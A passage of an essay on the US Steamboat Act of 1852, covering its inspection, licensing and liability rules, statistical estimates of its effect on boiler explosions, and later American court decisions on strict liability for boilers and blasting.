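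Licensed men had to help the inspectors and point out defects in their own boat, or lose their licences. This rule addressed concealment like that on the *Lost Warren*, whose engineers had not told the inspector about their patched boiler. An engineer still had to weigh his licence against his job, since the owner might dismiss him for reporting a fault.

An owner who hired an unlicensed engineer also risked punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation. In November 1864 the *John Rumsey* exploded near St Paul and injured Alvin Fay, a passenger on another boat, the *Albany*. In *Fay v. Davidson* (1868), the Minnesota Supreme Court held that the lack of a licence did not by itself prove that the engineer had caused the explosion. But if his negligence had caused it, the jury could add punitive damages because the owner had broken the licensing law. The owner could reduce them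 by showing that the engineer was skilled.

### The Evans safety guard

The act also required each high-pressure boiler to contain a piece of metal alloy that would melt and let steam escape if the boiler grew too hot, without any action by the engineer. Water boils at a higher temperature under higher pressure, so the hottest safe temperature depends on the pressure. The alloy on the outer boilers had to melt at the boiling point of water under the highest permitted pressure, and the alloy on the inner boilers at the boiling point under ten pounds more pressure.

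That was very hard to achieve. According to modern steam tables, water boils at about 344°F under 110 pounds of pressure and about 350°F under 120, so the alloys had to melt within a few degrees of the right temperature, even after months in a working boiler.

Cadwallader Evans, a Pittsburgh inventor, had used such an alloy in a safety guard that was supposed to warn the engineer of danger automatically. Captain Haldeman, the steamboat captain who had written to the Commissioner of Patents about explosions, was so confident in the guard that he offered to stand over a set of boilers and defy anyone to blow them up. According to Bernhardt, the Treasury had put it on hundreds of boats by 1855 to protect against careless or incompetent engineers. But the chemist James Booth had begun his experiments on a suitable alloy only in 1854, so the department was installing the guards while it was still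 trying to perfect the alloy they depended on.

Engineers called the guards "intolerable nuisances" and "humbug", and objected to losing control of their machinery. Their objections deserve some scepticism, because engineers had long disabled anything that limited their steam. But Bernhardt, who studied the Treasury's correspondence, concludes that the guards apparently did not work well. Owners and some inspectors also opposed them. By 1859 the engineers were in open revolt, and by the early 1860s the guards had disappeared.

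The supervising inspectors were usually more careful about inventions than the Treasury was in this case. Mashaw describes them investigating many patented boilers, gauges and lifeboats, rejecting those that did not work, and allowing alternatives to those that did. They also forbade local inspectors to approve boilers in which steam pressed directly on the alloy. A boiler too weak for the hydrostatic test visibly leaked water, whereas a faulty guard might go unnoticed until it was needed.

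### When the owner had to pay

The liability clauses filled a small part of the act. Section 30 set the general rule for passengers who were injured or lost baggage through an explosion, fire, collision or other cause. The master and owner had to pay "the full amount of damage" if the harm resulted from "any neglect to comply with the provisions of law herein prescribed" or from "known defects or imperfections of the steaming apparatus, or of the hull".

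Under section 30, a passenger who proved that a breach of the act had caused the injury did not also have to prove that a careful owner would have behaved differently. But this was not strict liability, because an owner who had obeyed the act and knew of no defect owed nothing under the section, even if the iron had a hidden flaw. The section did not specify whose knowledge of a defect counted or how a passenger could prove it.

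Section 28 imposed strict liability, but only on river steamers and only after a warning. If the pilot on watch thought it unsafe to continue because of darkness, fog or another cause, or the engineer thought so because of damage to the machinery, the boat had to stop as soon as it prudently could. The person in command could overrule them and continue, but he and the owners then had to pay for any resulting harm to passengers and their baggage, and "no degree of care or diligence" would excuse them.

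Suppose an engineer warned his captain at Louisville that the feed pump was failing, the captain carried on, and the boiler burst for lack of water. The owner had to pay even if he was not aboard and the crew had tended the pump carefully, which gave him a reason to choose a cautious captain. But the rule depended on the engineer being willing to challenge his captain and on someone surviving to testify about the warning.

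Section 9 worked similarly for repairs. If an inspector ordered a repair in writing and the master sailed without making it or getting the order overturned, the master and owner were liable for harm to passengers from the defects listed in the notice. The section made no exception for an owner who had taken other precautions. It was easier to use than section 28 because the inspector's notice was written evidence that the owner or master knew of the danger.

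None of these clauses made the owner pay people who were not passengers. A worker on the wharf could sue a careless engineer or pilot personally under section 30, though few engineers could have paid much. The act covered only steamers that carried passengers, and section 42 exempted ferries, tugs, towing boats, foreign and government vessels, and steamers of up to 150 tons that used canals. Freight boats remained under the 1838 inspection system. In their first annual report, the supervising inspectors asked Congress to bring ferries, freight boats and tugs under the new act, partly because these boats were colliding with passenger steamers.

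### Whether the presumption of negligence survived

Langlois and colleagues write that Congress, at the owners' urging, removed the 1838 rule that treated an explosion as proof of negligence. Burke had reported that the rule amounted to "absolute liability" in practice and was said to have driven respectable owners out of the business.

But the text of the act does not support the claim. None of its sections mentions the presumption. Section 9 replaced the old rules on inspection, pilots and the employment of engineers, not the rule on lawsuits. Section 44 repealed earlier laws only where they were "suspended by" or "inconsistent with" the new one. A lawyer for the owners could have argued that section 30 set out a complete new rule for passengers and so displaced the old one. But both rules could easily apply at once, because section 30 described some circumstances in which an owner was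 liable, while the presumption determined who had to prove what after an explosion.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision on the *New World* mentions the 1852 act but does not resolve the question, because the boat exploded before the act passed. The 1864 explosion of the *John Rumsey* is much better evidence. In *McMahon v. Davidson* (1867), the Minnesota Supreme Court dealt with a claim by a deckhand on the boat. In Fay's case, the same court reported that the presumption applied to the deckhand and extended it to Fay, who had been aboard a different boat. The court quoted the 1852 licensing rule and the 1838 presumption without suggesting any conflict. In Maryland, too, the federal circuit court in *The Highland Light* (1867) began its analysis of an explosion with the 1838 presumption.

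Langlois and colleagues are almost certainly wrong on this point. The presumption's survival mattered most to people whom section 30 did not cover. Fay, for example, was not a passenger of the *John Rumsey*'s owner. He still had to show that he was suing the right person. The defendant, William Davidson, said he had no share in the boat, only a pooling agreement with her owner to divide any difference between the earnings of their two boats. The Minnesota court held that if this was true, Davidson was not liable for her crew's actions.

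### Passing inspection was no defence

In *Swarthout v. New Jersey Steamboat Co.* (1872), the New York Court of Appeals rejected owners' argument that a boiler approved by the government must be good enough. A passenger was injured when part of a boiler gave way and steam escaped. An inspector had certified that the boilers and other steam machinery met the requirements of both federal acts, and the company claimed that this was a complete defence.

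The judges held unanimously that Congress had not taken away the ordinary right to sue for negligence. Congress had meant to make passengers safer, and the inspector's opinion was one piece of evidence to weigh against the opinions of other experts. Witnesses for the injured man had testified that the boiler was badly built or fastened, and that a better design, in use for years, would have prevented the accident.

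The court also thought the jury could infer a "known defect" under section 30. That was a generous reading, because the evidence it described showed that people in the trade knew of a better design, not that this company knew its own boiler was dangerous. On that reading, an owner risked liability by ignoring improvements that inspectors did not require. If the certificate had been a complete defence, he would have had little financial reason to do more than pass inspection.

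The certificate also did little to help the owners of the *Reliance*, which exploded in September 1878, the month after it was inspected and repaired. The explosion crippled a clergyman on board for life and killed the engineer on duty. In *Dunlap v. Steamboat Reliance* (1880), the federal circuit court in Georgia presumed negligence from the explosion under the general law on carrying passengers, without citing the 1838 act. The owners blamed a hidden flaw, but a surviving piece of the boiler was brittle from overheating, and the second engineer had admitted that he did not usually check the water level with the gauge cocks, small taps on the boiler. The inspectors had revoked his licence, and the court awarded the clergyman $5,000.

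## Whether the steamboat laws made boats safer

Explosions on the western rivers fell sharply in 1853, the first year of inspections under the 1852 act, and the act probably deserves much of the credit. The 1838 act is harder to judge. John Burke, in a 1966 article, described a failing unregulated system that gave way to increasingly enlightened federal regulation as public anger and scientific opinion wore down the belief that an owner's self-interest would keep passengers safe. Langlois and colleagues replied in a 1994 draft that steamboat travel had been growing safer since the 1820s, long before Congress required boiler tests. Their data support this claim for the 1830s but not for the 1840s.

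### Explosions for every mile travelled

Traffic on the western rivers grew more than fiftyfold between 1825 and 1860, so a count of explosions is a poor guide to the danger of a trip. Hunter complained in 1949 that nobody knew how far passengers had travelled. Economic historians later estimated the mileage, and David Denault combined it with a list of explosions he had corrected using directories of steamboats and their losses. He could then calculate yearly rates per million person-miles, where a person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile. The averages below give each year equal weight.

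| Years | Explosions per million person-miles | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–32 | 0.043 | 0.30 |
| 1833–38 | 0.023 | 0.26 |
| 1839–44 | 0.010 | 0.078 |
| 1845–52 | 0.0087 | 0.096 |
| 1853–60 | 0.0023 | 0.028 |

Someone on a thousand-mile trip had about a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying in an explosion at the 1845–52 rate, and about a 1-in-36,000 chance at the 1853–60 rate. Explosions fell from 103 to 47 and deaths from 1,191 to 578, although people travelled 72 percent more miles in the later period. The explosion rate in every year from 1853 to 1860 was lower than in any year before.

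Langlois and colleagues describe the rivers before 1852 as a system "steadily increasing boiler safety". That fits the years up to 1839, but from then until 1852 the explosion rate barely changed and the death rate rose. Denault, as Bernhardt reports, attributes the higher death rate to larger, more crowded boats, on which each explosion had more potential victims.

The risk before 1852 was still not extraordinary by later standards. Langlois and colleagues note that cars in the United States killed about 0.105 people per million vehicle-miles in the mid-1940s. The comparison understates how dangerous steamboats were relative to cars, because a car often carries several people and the steamboat figure leaves out fires, collisions and snags.

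### Separating the law from the trend

To estimate the effect of the laws, Langlois and colleagues used regression, a statistical method that relates an outcome to several factors at once and estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant. Their main model has this form:

ln(rate) = *a* + *b*₁ × year + *b*₂ × ln(age of fleet) + *b*₃ × ln(people per boat) + *b*₄ × law

The rate is explosions, or deaths, per million person-miles, and ln is the natural logarithm. The average age of the fleet stands in for the age of the boilers, and the number of people per boat for crowding. The last factor is a dummy variable, which equals 1 in the years 1853 to 1860 and 0 in earlier years. Because the outcome is a logarithm, switching the dummy from 0 to 1 multiplies the rate by *e* to the power *b*₄:

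- Explosions: *b*₄ = −1.049, and *e*^−1.049 ≈ 0.35, a fall of about 65 percent.
- Deaths: *b*₄ = −1.755, and *e*^−1.755 ≈ 0.17, a fall of about 83 percent.

Both estimates are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce effects this large, but they are imprecise. The draft's figures imply 95 percent ranges of roughly 34 to 81 percent for explosions and 42 to 95 percent for deaths.

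The controls worked less well. The coefficient on crowding implies that 10 percent more people per boat was associated with 48 percent more explosions per person-mile, which is hard to believe. Crowding and the calendar year rose together, so the regression could hardly separate their effects. Fleet age made no significant difference.

Langlois and colleagues tried a similar dummy variable for the 1838 act, but it was never significant and they did not print the estimate. Yet the explosion rate fell by more than half after 1838, from 0.023 to 0.010, and the number of explosions halved in one year, from 14 to 7. The rate had already been falling steeply, so the trend accounts for the drop in the regression. That is also the more likely explanation, given how little the 1838 inspections could detect and how few victims sued. But the data do not rule out a modest effect, and the Senate committee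 that criticised the act in its 1840 report still thought it had helped "in some degree".

A second method, Poisson regression, is better suited to small whole-number counts. As printed, its results imply that the 1852 act cut explosions by 80 percent and deaths by 66 percent, whereas the first method found the larger drop in deaths. The two columns in the draft are probably swapped. The t-statistic for explosions (the estimate divided by its standard error) is printed as about 20, but with 47 explosions after the act it could not be above about 11. With the labels swapped, the two methods nearly agree, and the Poisson estimates become 66 percent for explosions and 80 percent for deaths.

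### How well the 1852 result holds up

Langlois and colleagues also projected explosion rates for 1853 to 1860 by assuming the patterns of 1825 to 1851 had continued. The actual rates add up to 63 percent less than the projected ones, which means 47 explosions instead of about 131.

The projection starts too high, however. Its rate for 1853, 0.0095, is above the actual rate in three of the four years before. If the projection started from the actual average for 1849 to 1852 and fell at the same pace, the actual later rates would be only about a third below it. If it stayed at that average, they would be nearly 70 percent below it. The size of the effect therefore depends heavily on whether the slow progress of the 1840s would have continued.

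The timing of the fall in explosions is better evidence that the 1852 act worked than the size of the fall. Western boats had 16 explosions in 1852 and 5 in 1853. When Langlois and colleagues moved the start of their dummy variable for the act from 1852 to 1848 or 1850, it was not significant. When they moved it to 1854 or 1856, it was significant, but less strongly than at 1852. A dummy starting in 1854 or 1856 would pick up some of the act's effect even if the real change came in 1853, because most of the safer years still come after it. But the test cannot separate the act's effect from the effect of anything else that changed at about the same time.

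They also used a Chow test, which checks whether the same relationship held before and after the law. They report a result of 5.31, but their own figures give about 3.9. That still exceeds the threshold of 2.71, so the error doesn't change the conclusion. But the test deserves little weight, because the later regression estimates four numbers from only nine years of data, including 1852, before the main rules took effect.

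Two of the draft's tables also give different explosion rates for 1854 and 1856. Multiplying the rates by the traffic gives almost exactly ten and three explosions for one table, but fractions of an explosion for the other. The first table is therefore probably correct, and the difference is too small to matter.

The evidence on deaths is weaker. Congress acted after two unusually deadly years, 1850 and 1852, so some improvement was likely anyway. The improvement also faded, with explosion deaths rising from 20 in 1856 to 137 in 1859 and 111 in 1860. Explosions remained rare in those last years, but they killed an average of about 19 people each, up from 12 in 1845–52. The death rate for 1858 to 1860 was close to that of 1846, the safest of the eight years before the law. An 83 percent fall therefore overstates the lasting effect on deaths.

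### Claims made at the time

In August 1853, an engineer who had campaigned for the 1852 act declared it a success in a letter printed in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*. He claimed that no passenger had died on the Mississippi or its tributaries since 1 January, compared with more than 500 people in the same months of 1852. Denault counts only ten explosion deaths on the western rivers in all of 1853, so the first claim is believable if the dead were crew or died later in the year. For all of 1852, Denault found 238 deaths in 16 explosions on those rivers, so the engineer's figure for that year is far too high for explosions alone. The figure in the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*, more than 700 deaths from seven boiler explosions in the eight months before the act, is also far too high.

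News from the East was less encouraging. Scientific American's *Steamboat Accidents* reported in July 1853 that a flue had burst aboard another boat named the *New World* on the Hudson. Seven people died, although the boat's engineer was one of the most cautious in the country.

The supervising inspectors published their own comparison in 1857. They counted 1,571 deaths in the five years before the act, and 315 on the western rivers in the five years after it, a fall of 80 percent. Mashaw points out that the earlier number came from newspapers, which in the late 1850s reported nearly twice as many deaths as the inspectors did. Halving the earlier number leaves a fall of 60 percent.

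After the *Fanny Fern* exploded below Cincinnati early in 1858, killing fifteen people, Scientific American suspected in *Terrible Steamboat Explosion* that inspectors were growing careless. By April, after a series of fires, it wrote in *Burning of Steamboats* that accidents were becoming as common as before the act. That was wrong for explosions. The western rivers had five in 1858, compared with about thirteen a year in 1845–52. In December 1860, the magazine made the opposite mistake in *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860*, announcing that explosions had killed fewer people that year than in any year since the act. By Denault's count, the toll on the western rivers had been lower in five of the previous seven years.

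### Pumps, gauges, owners and experiments

Boats might have become safer without the act, because better equipment was spreading at about the same time. The most important was the doctor pump, already in wide use by 1852. Around 1850, glassmakers developed a tube that steam did not cloud, so an engineer could see the water level instead of opening taps and judging what came out. Boilermakers also learned to make the ends of boilers from wrought iron instead of cast iron.

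Equipment that spreads from boat to boat should reduce explosions gradually. The explosion rate fell somewhat around 1850, but far less than the 72 percent it fell between 1852 and 1853. The act also made some of this equipment compulsory. Owners without a doctor pump now had to find another way to keep the boiler water up at landings, and inspectors required steam gauges. Inventors took out about thirty patents on steam gauges in the 1850s, after almost none before. Bernhardt also cites Denault's view that the basic means of making a boiler safe were settled by 1850. If so, the act probably improved safety by bringing careless owners up to the standard of careful ones.

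Ownership also became more concentrated. Groups of five or more people owned 31.5 percent of western boats in 1840 but only 14.3 percent in 1860, while the share with a single owner rose from 17.3 to 27.4 percent. Langlois and colleagues argue that an owner with a larger stake has more reason to train and watch the crew. Concentrated ownership may have made boats safer in the 1850s, but it cannot explain the great improvement of the 1830s, when large groups were becoming more common. There are no ownership figures between 1840 and 1860, so nobody can check whether the change came before or after the 1852 act.

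Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than regulation did. A federal grant, which historians consider the first for scientific research, paid for the Franklin Institute's boiler experiments. Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, led the work from 1831 to 1836. Many people believed that water injected into a boiler full of very hot, dry steam would flash into vapour and burst the boiler. Bache's team found that the injection lowered the pressure, and that more water lowered it further. They also studied the taps engineers used to judge the water level. According to a passage from Burke's article, which a reader posted in the forum thread *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, the taps did not show the true level and a clean glass tube was much more reliable.

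These findings were slow to reach people on the rivers. Edmund Burke, the Commissioner of Patents, included long extracts in his report, and the government printed 10,000 copies in 1849. Langlois and colleagues call 1849 arguably a watershed in popular understanding. But none of their regressions measures the effect of research, and the dummy variable for 1850, the year after the report, was not statistically significant. Even officials still had gaps in their knowledge. In 1860 Benjamin Crawford, the supervising inspector for Pittsburgh, Wheeling and Cincinnati, wanted to know how much water an overheated boiler plate could turn into steam. He explained in Scientific American's *Cause of Boiler Explosions* that he found nothing in his books, so he heated some boiler iron and measured it himself.

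The effects of research and regulation on safety are hard to separate. Mashaw notes that the technical rules of the 1852 act reflected much of the scientific consensus. Inspectors enforcing those rules therefore applied research findings even to owners who had never heard of Bache.

### Which parts of the act worked

The regressions cannot show which part of the 1852 act made boats safer, because a single dummy variable represents all of its provisions. Langlois and colleagues especially credit the hydrostatic test, but they did not estimate its effect separately. Other evidence helps narrow the possibilities.

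The Evans safety guard cannot explain the fall in 1853, because chemists did not start work on a suitable alloy until 1854. Stamped boiler iron improved only new boilers, so its effect would have been gradual. The legal limit on steam pressure, 110 pounds per square inch, also looks like a doubtful explanation. Bernhardt found that crews usually ran at 175 to 200 pounds, and that inspectors were satisfied if they could hold them to 170. The *H. R. W. Hill* was carrying 120 pounds when it exploded at Baton Rouge in 1860 and killed 45 people. Its boiler also showed signs of an old crack, which the inspectors had either missed or not been there to see.

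That leaves the pressure tests, the repair orders, the rules on feed water and the licensing of engineers. Crawford's figures for his district show how inspectors applied some of these. In the year to September 1860, his inspectors examined 205 steamboats and found 11 defective boilers, which owners had to repair or scrap. They issued 1,024 licences to engineers and pilots and refused or revoked 30, mostly for drinking. None of the boats they had inspected exploded that year.

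Crawford was not neutral, since he had petitioned Congress for the act on behalf of Pittsburgh's engineers. One district's results for one year could also have been due to chance. But only six boats exploded on all the western rivers in 1860, so if three or four of those eleven boilers would otherwise have burst, his inspectors made a large difference.

Some owners evidently thought inspection was worth having. Mashaw cites reports that owners of exempt steamers asked for it, and that some companies refused to hire unlicensed engineers even for boats that were not required to carry licensed ones. These reports come from the inspectors themselves, but a later case supports them. In *Running Out of Steam*, Aldrich (2007) examined federal inspection of railway locomotives from 1912 to 1940, and his written sources suggest that inspection sharply reduced defects through the 1920s.

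Congress did not strengthen the presumption of negligence in 1852, so the presumption cannot explain the fall that followed. Langlois and colleagues write that the new act removed the presumption, though courts still applied it in the 1860s. The act's strict-liability clauses were new but too narrow to explain the fall. The great improvement came when Congress expanded inspection and added little to liability. This is evidence for inspection but only weak evidence against liability, because so few victims had ever sued.

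### The *Sultana* and the act of 1871

Denault's yearly figures in the draft end in 1860, five years before the worst steamboat explosion. On 27 April 1865, the *Sultana* blew up on the way from Vicksburg to St Louis, crowded far beyond capacity with Union soldiers released from Confederate prisons. *Plumbing & Mechanical* puts the dead at more than 1,800, though other estimates are lower, and describes reports of the cause as vague and conflicting. If 1,800 died, the explosion killed three times as many people as all the explosions on the western rivers from 1853 to 1860.

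The *Sultana* was a single wartime disaster, so it is poor evidence of how well inspectors worked in an ordinary year. But it shows that an eight-year average can be misleading when the worst accidents are rare and enormous. Explosions killed about 72 people a year on the western rivers in 1853–60. A disaster the size of the *Sultana* once every twenty years would add an average of 90 deaths a year, more than doubling the toll, and eight years of data could easily miss it.

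Congress replaced the inspection system on 28 February 1871 with *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life on board*. The act required yearly pressure tests for the boilers of all steamers, including the freight boats that the 1852 act had left out. Every steamer had to carry a pump strong enough to test its own boilers, so inspectors no longer depended on the government to supply one. Local inspectors who lacked the qualifications set out in the act lost their posts. To guard against fire, the act also required night watchmen on passenger boats and tightened the rules on flammable cargo.

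The act kept the 1852 law's idea of a metal that melts to give warning, but the metal now only had to melt in the heat of the furnace when the water fell too low.

Inspectors also gained a way to check how much pressure a boat had carried between visits. Until then, they had only the crew's word for it. Each boat now needed a steam register, which the inspectors locked away from the crew. It recorded every time the pressure passed the legal limit and the highest pressure reached.

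## How courts treated strict liability for exploding boilers and other industrial hazards

The steamboat acts did not cover boilers on land. When a factory boiler exploded in the 1860s or 1870s, the neighbours could not use the federal presumption of negligence or the narrow strict liability that the 1852 act imposed after an engineer's warning. They had to rely on the common law, the rules judges build up from case to case. An English decision about a flooded coal mine seemed to offer them strict liability, but leading American courts refused to apply it to boilers.

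### The English rule on dangerous things that escape

John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks owned a textile mill and hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir for it. Five old mine shafts, loosely filled with soil and rubbish, lay beneath the site. In 1860 the water broke through the shafts, ran along disused passages and flooded the working mine of Thomas Fletcher, who had to abandon it.

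Fletcher could not easily win a negligence claim. The mill owners had taken no part in the work and knew of no danger. The engineer and the contractor had noticed the shafts and failed to take reasonable care, but English law did not then hold employers liable for the negligence of independent contractors (Shugerman 2000, *The Floodgates of Strict Liability*).

Fletcher still won on appeal. Justice Blackburn wrote that a person who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". If it escapes, he is liable for the natural consequences, unless the victim was to blame or, perhaps, the cause was an act of God. Blackburn drew on older cases about straying cattle, leaking privies and fumes from chemical works. In each, one neighbour had created a danger for his own purposes and another had suffered without doing anything wrong.

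The House of Lords, the highest English court, agreed in *Rylands v Fletcher* in 1868. Lord Cranworth stated a rule of full strict liability, making the owner responsible "however careful he may have been". Lord Cairns limited the rule to a "non-natural use" of land, so Fletcher would have had no claim if water had collected naturally on the mill owners' land and drained into his mine. But Cairns did not explain how to tell a natural use from a non-natural one, so later judges could widen or narrow the rule by deciding which uses counted as natural.

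### Two boilers on land

The Saratoga Paper Company ran a mill in Schuylerville, New York, next to buildings owned by Harvey Losee. The mill boiled straw for paper in a very large rotary iron boiler, according to an early ruling in the case, the New York Supreme Court's *Losee v. Buchanan* (1868). The boiler exploded and landed on Losee's property. He sued the company, two of its directors, and the Clutes, who had made the boiler.

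The first trial judge held the company and its directors liable regardless of negligence, and refused to hear evidence that they had been careful. A higher court reversed him. At the second trial, the jury found the company negligent but cleared the directors. The final appeal was therefore about whether the two directors, Buchanan and Bullard, were still liable. Shugerman writes that the boiler exploded without negligence by the owner, but the jury's verdict against the company contradicts this.

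The evidence shows how much a negligence trial can depend on details. The boiler had been leaking, and the engineer had lowered the pressure from 120 pounds to 110. The judge told the jury that the directors were not liable for the leak if this was a prudent and sufficient precaution. They were also not liable if the cause was a flaw in the cast iron that no known test could have revealed. Under strict liability, the jury would not have needed to consider either point.

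New York's highest court ruled for the directors in *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873). Judge Earl rejected *Rylands* as contrary to settled American law, which required proof of negligence when a dam burst, a fire spread to a neighbour's woods, or a driver ran someone down. He also cited a Pennsylvania case in which a boiler explosion at a grist mill killed a customer's horse, and the customer had to prove negligence. Earl thought it illogical to protect property more strictly than people, so if a passer-by scalded by the boiler had to prove negligence, the owner of a damaged building should have to as well.

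Losee also lost against the boiler's manufacturers, in *Losee v. Clute* (1873). The evidence suggested that they had made the boiler badly from poor iron, knowing that it would run close to houses and shops. But the New York Court of Appeals held that their duty was to the company that had bought the boiler, not to its neighbours.

Three years later, the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered a similar explosion in *Marshall v. Welwood*. The trial judge had told the jury that the boiler's owner was liable even if he had used all possible skill. Chief Justice Beasley conceded that this followed from *Rylands*, since water is no more likely to escape from a reservoir than steam from a boiler, but he disagreed with *Rylands* itself. In his view, Blackburn had turned a few exceptions into a general principle. Even the old rule on straying cattle was limited, since the owner had to pay for the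 grass they ate but not for a person they unexpectedly injured. Chemical works in a town, he added, were already close to being an unlawful nuisance.

Beasley also pointed out that if the same engine had exploded while pulling a train, an injured traveller would have had to prove negligence. He saw no reason for a different rule when the engine stood on private land. The court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether the owner had been careless.

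Victims of exploding boilers still had a remedy under both decisions. But the owner of a building beside a paper mill had a harder case than the owner of one beside a steamboat landing, who could rely on the 1838 law's presumption of negligence.

### Whether the general good pays for the damage

Earl's opinion is famous mainly for its argument about progress. He wrote that civilised life requires factories, machinery, dams, canals and railways, and that everyone who lives in society gives up some rights in exchange for its advantages. He reasoned that a neighbour whose property suffers an unavoidable accident has already been compensated "by the general good, in which he shares", and is free to put the same kind of machinery on his own land.

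But everyone shares the benefit, while one household bears the loss. Suppose, using invented figures, that a mill is worth an extra $10 a year to each of 500 households in a village, and that once in twenty years its boiler destroys a $2,000 house. The village gains $5,000 a year and loses an average of $100, so the mill is well worth having. Over twenty years, however, the household whose house is destroyed gains $200 from the mill and loses $2,000. The argument is a good reason to allow the mill, but it does not explain why that household should pay for the accident.

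Earl's point about equal rights is stronger when people impose similar risks on each other. If every household keeps a stove, each puts the others at about the same risk of fire, and making households pay for the accidental fires they cause would mostly move money among them, minus legal fees. But few people in Schuylerville had a large industrial boiler, and Losee's right to install one did not reduce the danger from his neighbour's.

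A better defence of Earl's rule is that factory owners may not capture all the benefits they create. If the mill in the example earned its owner a profit of only $80 a year, an expected $100 in accident payments would close it, and the village would lose far more than it saved. This is a valid objection to strict liability where an activity greatly benefits people who do not pay for it. But it depends on the industry, and Earl did not examine the profits of the paper company or any other business. The village could also subsidise such a mill directly to keep it open, rather than leave the cost of accidents to its neighbours.

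### Did negligence subsidise industry?

Historians have argued about whether nineteenth-century judges used the negligence standard to help industry at the expense of its victims. Morton Horwitz argued in *The Transformation of American Law* (1977) that they did. In his account, older law had often made people pay for the harm they caused without proof of fault. Judges replaced that rule with negligence in the decades before the Civil War, which let canals, mills and railways grow without paying for all the damage they did. Horwitz saw this as a hidden subsidy that legislators did not have to defend as they would a tax.

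Gary Schwartz replied to Horwitz in *Tort Law and the Economy in Nineteenth-Century America* (1981), after reading the appeal decisions of California and New Hampshire. He doubted that the older law had been as strict as Horwitz supposed, and found that judges often applied negligence sternly to railways and other large businesses and decided doubtful points in victims' favour. Shugerman thinks that American courts did at first subsidise industry, but he calls Schwartz's article the most persuasive historical case against that view.

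Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a subsidy. Whatever judges intended, a negligence rule makes a dangerous business cheaper to run than strict liability would, because other people bear the cost of accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented. Whether judges chose the rule for that reason seems to vary by court and by type of victim.

Pennsylvania's judges were unusually open about their reasons. In 1886 the state's supreme court refused to make a coal company pay for polluting a stream with mine water, writing that "trifling inconveniences to particular persons must sometimes give way" to the needs of a great community. In 1891 the same court held Andrew Carnegie's company liable without fault for damage from its coke ovens. It said that a manufacturer "is serving himself in his own way" and has no special claim to protection. Three judges joined both decisions,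 including the one who wrote the first.

Shugerman attributes the change mainly to the Johnstown Flood. In May 1889, a dam in Pennsylvania burst and killed about 2,000 people. The lake behind it belonged to a fishing club for the rich, whose members included Carnegie. Two months later, the *American Law Review* argued that courts should adopt *Rylands* so that juries rather than judges would decide such cases. A month before the flood, Ohio's supreme court had required proof of negligence in a boiler explosion case. It adopted *Rylands* in January 1891, though that case involved flooding from a coal company's operations, not steam.

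By Shugerman's count, fifteen states and the District of Columbia had firmly accepted *Rylands* by the early 1910s. Nine more states leaned towards it, five wavered and only three consistently rejected it. This is strong evidence against the usual account that American courts kept to negligence until the middle of the twentieth century, and it weakens the claim that judges were determined to protect industry.

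But the count is limited evidence about boilers, because many of the cases were about water. Shugerman treats a state as accepting *Rylands* if its courts cited the strict-liability rule with approval and did not later cast doubt on it. Wisconsin's court, which he lists as leaning, cited *Rylands* as valid but did not hold the defendant liable regardless of fault. His explanation also needs some qualification. Five of the fifteen states had adopted the rule before the flood, so the disaster may have sped up a change that was already under way.

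The subsidy argument is strongest for injured workers. According to *Compendium Chp 2 Historical Development of Workmens Compensation* (2021), judges feared the consequences of letting employees recover for their fellow workers' carelessness, and gave employers extra defences against such claims. The owners of the steamboat *New World* had tried to use one of those defences to limit what they owed the crew.

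### Blasting, gunpowder and the six factors

Strict liability was already established for blasting when Earl wrote. In the 1840s a company blasting a canal at Cohoes, New York, threw rocks and earth against a neighbour's house, knocking down the stoop and part of the chimney. New York's highest court made the company pay without proof of negligence. Earl accepted this decision but thought boilers were different, because the rocks hitting the house were the direct and necessary result of the canal company's blasting, while the paper company had not meant its boiler to explode.

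The same court soon made that distinction harder to defend. In *Heeg v. Licht* (1880), it held the owner of a gunpowder store strictly liable for an explosion that was as accidental as a boiler's. The court stressed that even the greatest care could not remove the danger. A boiler's owner could at least test it and keep the water high, so a negligence rule could do more to prevent explosions.

New York then limited the blasting rule. From 1893, neighbours had to prove negligence if only shock waves, and not flying rock, had damaged their property. The court feared that strict liability would stop landowners from improving their property.

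The New York Court of Appeals ended that rule in *Spano v. Perini Corp.* (1969). On 27 November 1962, contractors building a tunnel for New York City set off 194 sticks of dynamite 125 feet from Ann Spano's garage in Brooklyn. The explosion allegedly wrecked the garage and damaged a customer's car. The trial judge awarded about $4,400 for the garage and $329 for the car, although neither owner had tried to prove carelessness.

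Chief Judge Fuld wrote that the court's 1893 decision had confused whether blasting should be allowed with "who should bear the cost of any resulting damage". Only the second question was in dispute, and Fuld saw no reason why an innocent neighbour should bear that cost. The same reply works against Earl's argument about the general good in *Losee*, though Fuld did not discuss that case. Spano did not win automatically, because the contractors' expert blamed poor maintenance for the damage and a lower court still had to decide whether the blasting had caused it.

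Most other states already had strict liability for blasting. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, had included the rule in its *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of the law that courts often follow but do not have to. The 1938 version applied strict liability to "ultrahazardous" activities. The second version changed the term to "abnormally dangerous" activities and gave courts six factors to consider, which Sykes (2007), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor*, sets out:

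- how likely the activity is to cause some harm;
- how great the harm is likely to be;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- how far the activity is a matter of common usage;
- whether the place is inappropriate for it;
- how far its dangers outweigh its value to the community.

A judge decides whether an activity qualifies, and no single factor is decisive. The paper company's boiler would have been a doubtful case. It stood among houses and shops, and an explosion could destroy much of a village street. But steam boilers were valuable and in common use by 1873, and an owner could prevent most explosions by testing the boiler and running it properly.

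The Institute's third version is simpler. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. Location is no longer a separate factor. Anyone claiming strict liability for a frontier AI model would probably have to argue from one of these tests.

### The leaking tank car

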